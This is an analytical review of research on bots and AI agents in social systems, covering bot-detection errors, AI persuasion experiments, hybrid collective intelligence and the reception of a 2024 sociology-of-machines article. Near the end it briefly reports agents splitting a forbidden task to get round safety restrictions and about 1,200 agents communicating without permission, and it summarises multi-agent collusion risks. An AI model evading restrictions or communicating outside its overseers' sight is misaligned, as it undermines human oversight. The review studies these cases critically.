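The two Catalan studies also report different shares of bots, with the second estimating about four accounts in ten. *Social Bots' Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) puts the share at 22 per cent. Some of this variation may be real, but the different figures for the same referendum suggest that the estimates depend heavily on the method.

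Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer, the tool social scientists used most. It gives each account a score between 0 and 1, and researchers choose a cut-off above which they classify an account as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser ran it daily for three months on 4,134 accounts that were known or labelled as human or bot, including those of politicians and self-declared bots. They then weighted the results to represent a population with 15 per cent bots. At a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, 41 per cent of the accounts Botometer flagged as bots were human, and it missed about 80 per cent of the bots.

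The cause is mostly arithmetic. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detection tool flags a fifth of them, or 300. If it also flags about 210 of the 8,500 humans, it is wrong about only one human in forty, but two in five of the flagged accounts belong to people. A researcher who counted the flagged accounts would also report that about 5 per cent of accounts are bots, when the true share is 15 per cent.

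Stella and colleagues used a different classifier with the opposite tendency. On test data it recognised 99 per cent of bots but only 88 per cent of humans. If those rates held for the Catalan data, it would have labelled one account in three a bot when the true share was about one in four.

One defence is that the errors matter less in large samples. *Opinion manipulation on Farsi Twitter* accepts that Botometer cannot reliably classify a single account, but reports that average scores still fall as one moves from automated to genuine users. Average scores are enough to compare large groups, but they are less helpful for the claim that bots target influential humans, which depends on knowing which accounts are bots and whom they contacted. The same pattern could appear if the software mistook busy activists who write to famous people for bots.

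Bots are also a poor explanation for why false news spreads more widely than true news. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) found that bots accelerated true and false stories equally, so they attributed the difference to people. False stories were more novel, and replies to them expressed more fear, disgust and surprise. Tsvetkova and colleagues accept this finding, which is compatible with their view that bots increase misinformation, because bots that speed up all news also speed up false news. But removing the bots would not remove the advantage that false stories have over true ones. The finding has the same weakness as the other findings because it also relied on Botometer, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser note.

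### Reddit as a contrast

Reddit users post in communities that have their own moderators, vote contributions up or down and discuss them at length. Tsvetkova and colleagues say that political misinformation, polarisation and conflict are less pronounced on Reddit than on Twitter, and attribute this to the sites' different structures. The explanation is plausible, but they cite no study that separates the effect of structure from that of other differences, such as who uses each site and why.

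Many Reddit bots are openly bots. One called haiku_robot posts comic verse, and moderators use another, Automod, to enforce their community's rules. Automod takes over menial tasks but does not always save work, because moderators have to keep updating it and answer users it has wrongly banned. Users who reply to the entertainment bots pick up the words and mood of the bots' posts even though they can see they are talking to a simple script, so emotional contagion evidently does not require a machine to pass as human.

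However, Reddit's moderation does not keep covert machines out. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted undisclosed AI-generated comments in a community where people invite others to change their minds. The comments relied more on authority and outside sources, and less on personal experience, than human counter-arguments there did.

### When the direct influence is strong

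Language models can now persuade people directly, so the preprint's starting assumption that its bots, which mostly retweet, persuade few people directly is out of date. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than untrained people, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

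The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Because the experiments assigned conversations at random, they are strong evidence that the conversations changed what people said they believed and, in the last experiment, what they gave. They do not show how far such a change spreads. Suppose an AI persuades ten people, and each persuaded person persuades r others on average, where r is less than 1. The total persuaded is then 10 / (1 − r), which is 12.5 people if r is 0.2 and 50 if r is 0.8. An experiment on separate individuals measures the initial ten but not r. To estimate r, researchers would have to assign conversations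 at random within a real network and then question the participants' friends.

A larger direct effect does not necessarily mean a larger r. If the mechanism in *The strength of weak bots* is right, people whose views an AI has changed a lot may be worse at convincing their friends. Some evidence points the other way. In an experiment described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more willing to share an opposing argument if they thought an AI had written it. But the experiment measured willingness to share, not whether people shared the argument or whether it convinced anyone.

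### Why different errors help a group

For collective decisions, the preprint's main claim is that algorithms introduce diversity and can therefore make groups more accurate. When a group averages its estimates, the following always holds:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

The variance measures how spread out the estimates are. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 104, 108 and 112. Their average is 108, which is off by 8. Adding a machine that guesses 84 brings the average to 102, which is off by only 2, even though the machine is less accurate than any of the people. A machine that guesses 108 is twice as accurate, but adding it instead would leave the average at 108. A group therefore benefits from a machine whose errors differ from its members' errors, and even a fairly accurate machine adds little if it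 is wrong in the same direction.

Machines can also give people ideas they would not have had. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite an analysis of 71 years of professional Go players' moves, which found that players adopted novel strategies and made better decisions after DeepMind's program AlphaGo appeared in 2016. This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine, though a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the program's influence from other changes in the game. It is weaker evidence that machines make play more diverse, because players can become more alike if they all learn the same new moves from one program.

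People do not always pass on what a machine has found. The preprint describes a 2022 experiment by Levin Brinkmann and others in which participants solved a problem one after another in chains, with algorithms taking some of the places. An algorithm's unusual solution helped the people directly after it, but the benefit faded because people were more likely to copy human solutions than algorithmic ones. Pescetelli, a co-author of the 2024 article, found something similar in a team prediction task, where an algorithm that promoted minority opinions made individuals more accurate but not the team.

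Combining the answers mechanically avoids this problem but can create another. A project on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify scientific data, searched telescope images for supernovae, or exploding stars. Volunteers and software together identified candidates better than either did alone. Tsvetkova and colleagues add that the hybrid approach made volunteers less likely to stay, and infer a trade-off between efficiency and engagement. They cite different papers for the accuracy and for the loss of volunteers, so the evidence for the trade-off does not come from one project that measured both. One of the papers on volunteers reports that mundane images increase participation, so software that filters them out may remove part of what keeps people involved. If volunteers leave, the software loses the human judgements it depends on.

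### Whether machines add diversity

Later findings are mixed. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks. But Nikolas Zöller and colleagues reported in 2025 that mixed groups of physicians and language models diagnosed written medical cases more accurately than groups of only physicians or only models. They attributed this to physicians and models making different errors.

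The studies differ in how they combined human and machine judgements. In the typical experiment in the meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then decided, so the result depended on whether that person could tell good advice from bad. Zöller's team collected the diagnoses separately and merged them with a formula, which preserved the differences between them. In the example above, averaging separate guesses with the first machine's 84 gave an error of 2. If the three people see the 84 first and each move halfway towards it, they guess 94, 96 and 98. The average of all four is then 93, an error of 7, because every guess now includes part of the machine's error.

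This matters more as people consult the same few language models. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues argued in 2026 that such models make people write and reason more alike. If so, people who ask a model before they answer will tend to make similar mistakes, much as trading programs do when they react to the same information.

The preprint's claim therefore holds for machines whose errors differ from the group's, provided people form their own judgements first. In a 2024 review, *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Hao Cui and Yasseri likewise treated a group's diversity and the way its members interact as conditions for success. Yasseri and colleagues now say that whether humans and machines complement each other has to be established case by case, and that their interdependence can also produce correlated errors. A group with many machines is not necessarily diverse, since a thousand assistants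 running on one model may all make the same mistake.

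## What the authors recommend and how the agenda was received

Tsvetkova and colleagues end their review with advice for researchers, policymakers and the engineers who design machines. They want researchers to start soon because they expect more sophisticated AI to make groups of humans and machines harder to understand.

### Advice to researchers

On method, the authors mainly recommend comparing human-only, mixed and machine-only groups, and comparing hidden bots with bots that people know about. Researchers can use hidden bots to detect first-order differences, and declared bots and machine-only groups to detect second-order ones. Studying third-order effects also requires observing the people after the machines have gone, a step the authors do not list.

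They also want a common framework for simulations that would set out how simulated humans and bots differ in their goals, information, accuracy and ability to learn. They suggest borrowing from existing models of two different kinds of actor, such as predators and prey. This would help resolve conflicts between simulations of social media bots, in which each team chose its own rules for how people change their minds.

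Outside the laboratory, Tsvetkova and colleagues recommend studying multiplayer games, dating markets with chatbots, and traffic that includes driverless cars. They also encourage experiments in online communities that already have many bots. They say researchers should intervene as little as possible, perhaps use covert bots only where such bots already exist, and make sure the bots do nothing unusual or harmful. The condition about existing bots would not have stopped University of Zurich researchers from posting undisclosed AI comments on Reddit, because Reddit already had covert bots. Whether the guidance ruled out the study would have depended on what the researchers considered unusual or harmful.

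### Advice to designers

Tsvetkova and colleagues recommend training machines separately for dealing with people and for dealing with other machines. They note, for example, that bargaining algorithms trained on human-only markets adapt poorly when people know they are negotiating with a machine, and that driverless cars trained on human driving can cause traffic jams when they meet each other.

The advice assumes that a machine can detect whether its partner is a human or a machine, which is difficult when a bot is covert. It suits specialised programs better than general-purpose language models, which may deal with a person and several other programs during one task. The authors also propose a ranked set of rules for how machines treat each other, modelled on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but they do not draft the rules.

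Their other proposals, negative feedback and modularity, come from the study of complex systems. Negative feedback opposes a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. A modular system has parts with few links between them, so a failure in one part is less likely to reach the rest. Both can make a system more stable, but modularity would also limit the reach of helpful machines as well as harmful ones, a drawback the authors do not discuss. The noisy bots in the colouring game helped most in well-connected positions.

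The recommendations also differ on how human-like machines should be. The authors advise designers to encourage emotional recognition, awareness of context and cultural sensitivity, but they tell policymakers that machines are often more useful when they are "alien". Both could hold if a machine communicated like a person but contributed something people do not, though the authors don't explain this.

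### Whether variety protects

The authors' central advice to policymakers is to protect "ecological diversity", meaning variety in the machines' design, information, speed and goals. They argue that similar machines react alike. In LSE's *How can we understand AI?*, Tsvetkova explains that trading programs often learn from the same data and so "converge to very similar behaviour". Their sales can then set off further sales, as in the flash crash. The argument is that more varied machines would stop this from continuing, because some would hold steady or buy while others sold.

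The preprint's best evidence that variety protects a system comes from Wikipedia. When ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism almost instantly, stopped working, the site still repaired the damage, but more slowly. Other bots, editors with semi-automatic tools and editors with ordinary web browsers were doing the same job in different ways. The case supports having backups at least as much as it supports variety. An identical bot on another server would also have helped, unless the fault was in their shared code.

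Whether variety protects a system also depends on how the machines vary. Suppose ten trading programs each sell once when the price has fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers the price by another 1. If all ten sell after a fall of 3, a shock of 2 triggers no sales and the price falls by only 2. If their limits are instead 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the same shock triggers the two programs with the lowest limits. Their sales take the fall to 4, which triggers two more, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is down by 12. The varied programs crash the market even though their average limit is 5.5, higher than the identical programs' limit of 3. In Granovetter's model of the riot, too, the riot spreads because people's thresholds differ. If a hundred people each needed fifty others to start first, none of them would riot.

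Variety does help when the programs respond in opposite directions. If five of them sell after a fall of 3 and the other five buy, and each purchase raises the price by 1, the initial fall stays at 3. Regulators would therefore need this kind of variety, since machines that respond in the same direction at different moments can make matters worse.

Variety can cause other problems, some of which the review describes. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite research which found that differences between firms' pricing technology weakened competition. If one shop can change its prices every hour and its rival only once a week, the slower shop has little reason to cut its price, because the faster one will match the cut within the hour. Machines with different owners and tasks can also undo each other's work, as CyberBot II and AnomieBOT did on Wikipedia. The authors acknowledge that a mixture of independent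 bots can cause small-scale complications, and they present Wikipedia's approval process as proof that a community can govern its bots without making them uniform.

The claim that similar machines react alike is also open to question. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that groups of identical language models can end up behaving differently, depending on how an interaction starts, who talks to whom and what each model has seen so far. This is a good reason not to assume that the same model will always behave the same way, but it mainly concerns differences between groups. Within a group, language models can settle on a shared convention, as they did in one experiment that Ferrarotti and colleagues cite. A regulator who fears a crash in a particular market therefore still has to worry about uniformity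 within that market.

Tsvetkova and colleagues propose no measure of diversity and don't say how much would be enough. They could have borrowed a measure from competition policy, where authorities square each firm's market share and add up the squares. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equally large firms that would make a market just as concentrated. Ten trading firms with a tenth of the market each count as ten. But if seven of them run the same model and the other three each have their own, the models' shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares add up to 0.52, which is equivalent to about 1.9 equally used models. A regulator would still have to decide whether to count firms, models, training data or goals, and the calculation ignores whether the machines react in opposite directions.

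### Many machines and existential risk

Tsvetkova and colleagues ask policymakers to treat AI as a multitude of machines and algorithms rather than as "a single existential threat". Their opening paragraph mentions the fear of an uncontrollable general AI, then points out that simple programs can also cause harm when there are many of them and they depend on each other. This is true, and a useful warning to anyone who thinks only intelligent machines can be dangerous. But they give no argument that the threat from general AI is unreal or unlikely. The number of machines is a separate question from how much damage they could do, and policymakers can take both seriously.

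Four months after the article appeared, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also examined interactions among many machines, but as a possible source of severe risk. Their co-authors include Rahwan, whose work on machine behaviour the 2024 article builds on. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure, which Campedelli (2025) summarises in *A Criminology of Machines*. Agents may fail to cooperate although they share a goal (miscoordination), fail to cooperate because their goals differ (conflict), or cooperate in ways people do not want (collusion). Hammond and colleagues also warn that a group of agents may acquire abilities or goals that its designers never intended.

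Campedelli takes his examples from that report and from a 2025 survey by Christian Schroeder de Witt. Two of them, the flash crash and the German petrol stations, are also discussed by Tsvetkova and colleagues. Another is an experiment in which agents got round safety restrictions by splitting a forbidden task into parts, so that together they achieved what no single agent could. This is a collective outcome in the sense Tsvetkova and colleagues use, so the contrast between one great threat and many small machines is hard to maintain.

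The contrast also relies on the observation that most machines then active among people were simple. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate environments had communicated without permission. These agents are far more sophisticated than the simple scripts in the review, so the authors' description of the typical machine is out of date where the risk is greatest, but their case for studying machines in groups is stronger than before.

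### How the authors promoted and developed the agenda

The authors began publicising the article as soon as it appeared. Tsvetkova made the case in *Social science can no longer ignore the social actions of intelligent machines* (2024), published on an LSE blog on 23 October. The next day, Trinity College Dublin issued a press release, *Time to reboot how we think about human and machine interactions* (2024), in which Yasseri, by then a professor at Trinity, said that "agency, social cognition, and creative communication" no longer belonged to humans alone. This claim goes well beyond the preprint's definition of social behaviour, which requires only two-way influence. The LSE article on Tsvetkova's work also repeats the story of the feuding Wikipedia bots without the later correction.

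Tsvetkova later revised the definition in *Intelligent Machines Are Social Actors*. A machine is an actor if it takes in information, makes a decision and carries it out. Its actions are social if they take place in a space it shares with others, because they can affect them indirectly. The new definition covers bots that always contribute, which the old one did not, but it excludes very little. Tsvetkova counts robot vacuum cleaners as intelligent machines, and a thermostat in a shared office would seem to qualify too.

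In the essay, Tsvetkova extends the agenda to systems of several AI agents and proposes that their designers learn from management research about chains of command and team composition. She repeats the call to compare mixed groups with all-human and all-machine ones, and adds that some activities may no longer need people. She also wants programming to become essential training for social science students, and teams that build language models and robots to be required to include social scientists. Her boldest prediction is that people's weaker cooperation with machines is "bound to spill over" into their dealings with each other and reduce trust in general. The evidence for this is thin. The driving experiment that Yasseri and colleagues cite found a lasting change only within the same pairs of people.

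The agenda also has a research centre, the Joint Centre for the Sociology of Humans and Machines (SOHAM), which Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin launched in April 2025. SOHAM describes its field in the words of the article's title. It runs seminars, a journal club and public lectures, and hosts visiting researchers. Yasseri leads the centre and holds a chair named after Workday, a company that sells software for managing staff and finances. At the launch, a Workday director called links with industry "crucial". This connection is relevant to readers when the centre studies how software changes work and who is responsible for its decisions, though it does not discredit the centre's research.

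Those questions are central to the chapter that Yasseri published with Cui and Mutzner in October 2026. The 2024 article concentrates on networks of people and machines and mentions organisations mainly as context. According to the chapter, roles, incentives and accountability largely determine whether people and machines achieve more together. For instance, a company that gives its software a woman's name and an assistant's job title may also attach to it expectations about women and assistants. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner want researchers to examine whether people can contest a machine's decisions. They also acknowledge that explicitly sociological research on humans and machines is still fairly limited, two years after the 2024 article called for a new sociology.

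### What other researchers made of it

Independent researchers have mostly accepted the article's central claim and disputed its scope. Campedelli mentions it only in passing, alongside two older works, as an example of new research on how people live and work with technology. He then argues that interaction between machines is a distinct kind of interaction that scholars hardly understand, and that criminologists should study it. He distinguishes between behaviour that breaks expectations, behaviour that breaks rules, and crime. Two pricing programs that collude without breaking any law would fall into the first category.

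Ferrarotti and colleagues make the criticism more directly. They list the article with two others that call for studying humans and machines together, and say that such work "mostly emphasizes how machines influence humans". They want a sociology of machines that focuses on how language models affect each other. Campedelli is one of their paper's two lead authors, so the two criticisms are not independent.

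This criticism is fair about emphasis, but Tsvetkova and colleagues do not neglect dealings between machines. They include them in their second-order differences, recommend experiments on all-machine networks and ask engineers to design for such encounters. Their examples of trading programs, pricing programs and Wikipedia bots all involve machines that respond to each other. But nearly everything in the sections on cooperation, contagion and collective decisions concerns what machines do to people, and the table summarising the evidence lists outcomes for mixed groups only. This emphasis follows from their decision to cover machines that share a social environment with humans.

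Ferrarotti and colleagues also explain how language models differ from simple bots, which the 2024 article does not do. A model enters a group with knowledge and social habits from its training, and it adapts to what it reads there. But this usually doesn't change the model itself, so a habit formed in one conversation can vanish in the next unless someone gives the model a record of the first. In a mixed group, the people may therefore keep an effect going after the models have lost it.

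Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, goes further and proposes a separate field to study how AI agents interact with each other. He credits Tsvetkova and her co-authors with showing that nobody can derive the results of a mixed system from the humans or the machines alone. Their article is a selective review, however, and it argues for this view and illustrates it without demonstrating it. Researchers in Bülbül's proposed field would look for "artificial social facts", patterns that arise from repeated interaction between agents, cannot be reduced to any one agent and then shape how others behave.

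The proposed boundary would be hard to draw in practice. On Wikipedia, a researcher who looked only at the bots would have missed the developers and editors behind their apparent conflicts. Bülbül's field fits laboratory populations of language models better, since the experimenter can keep people out once the experiment starts.

None of these works is a rebuttal, and sociologists who study AI do not always use the article. Solaroli and Garzonio (2026), in *A Sociological Eye on AI*, reviewed social science publications on generative AI and discussed machine agency at length, but did not cite the article. Their review was not meant to be systematic, so the omission is only weak evidence of limited uptake. Bülbül describes another 2026 review, by Liu in *Sociology Compass*, as evidence that the sociology of AI has become a substantial field concerned with AI's effects on society. Much of the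 research in that field is about work, inequality and institutions, which the 2024 article hardly covers. People who write about AI risk seem to give sociology even less attention. Campedelli found the word "sociology" only once in the nearly 100 pages by Hammond and colleagues, in a reference to a 1998 article.

In *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?*, Marres (2026) introduces a deeper disagreement about whether the study of society should imitate the natural sciences. She reports an argument by Petter Törnberg and Justus Uitermark that models of complex systems treat society as the product of basic elements and rules, whereas people change the rules when they learn about them. They criticize computational social science in general, but the objection applies to an agenda that relies on simulated agents and network experiments. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe an example themselves: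 as researchers get better at detecting Twitter bots, the bots' makers design better disguises, so findings about how bots behave soon go out of date.

In the Wikipedia dispute, Geiger and Halfaker could make sense of the revert counts only after reading individual cases, which shows how interpretative work can help.
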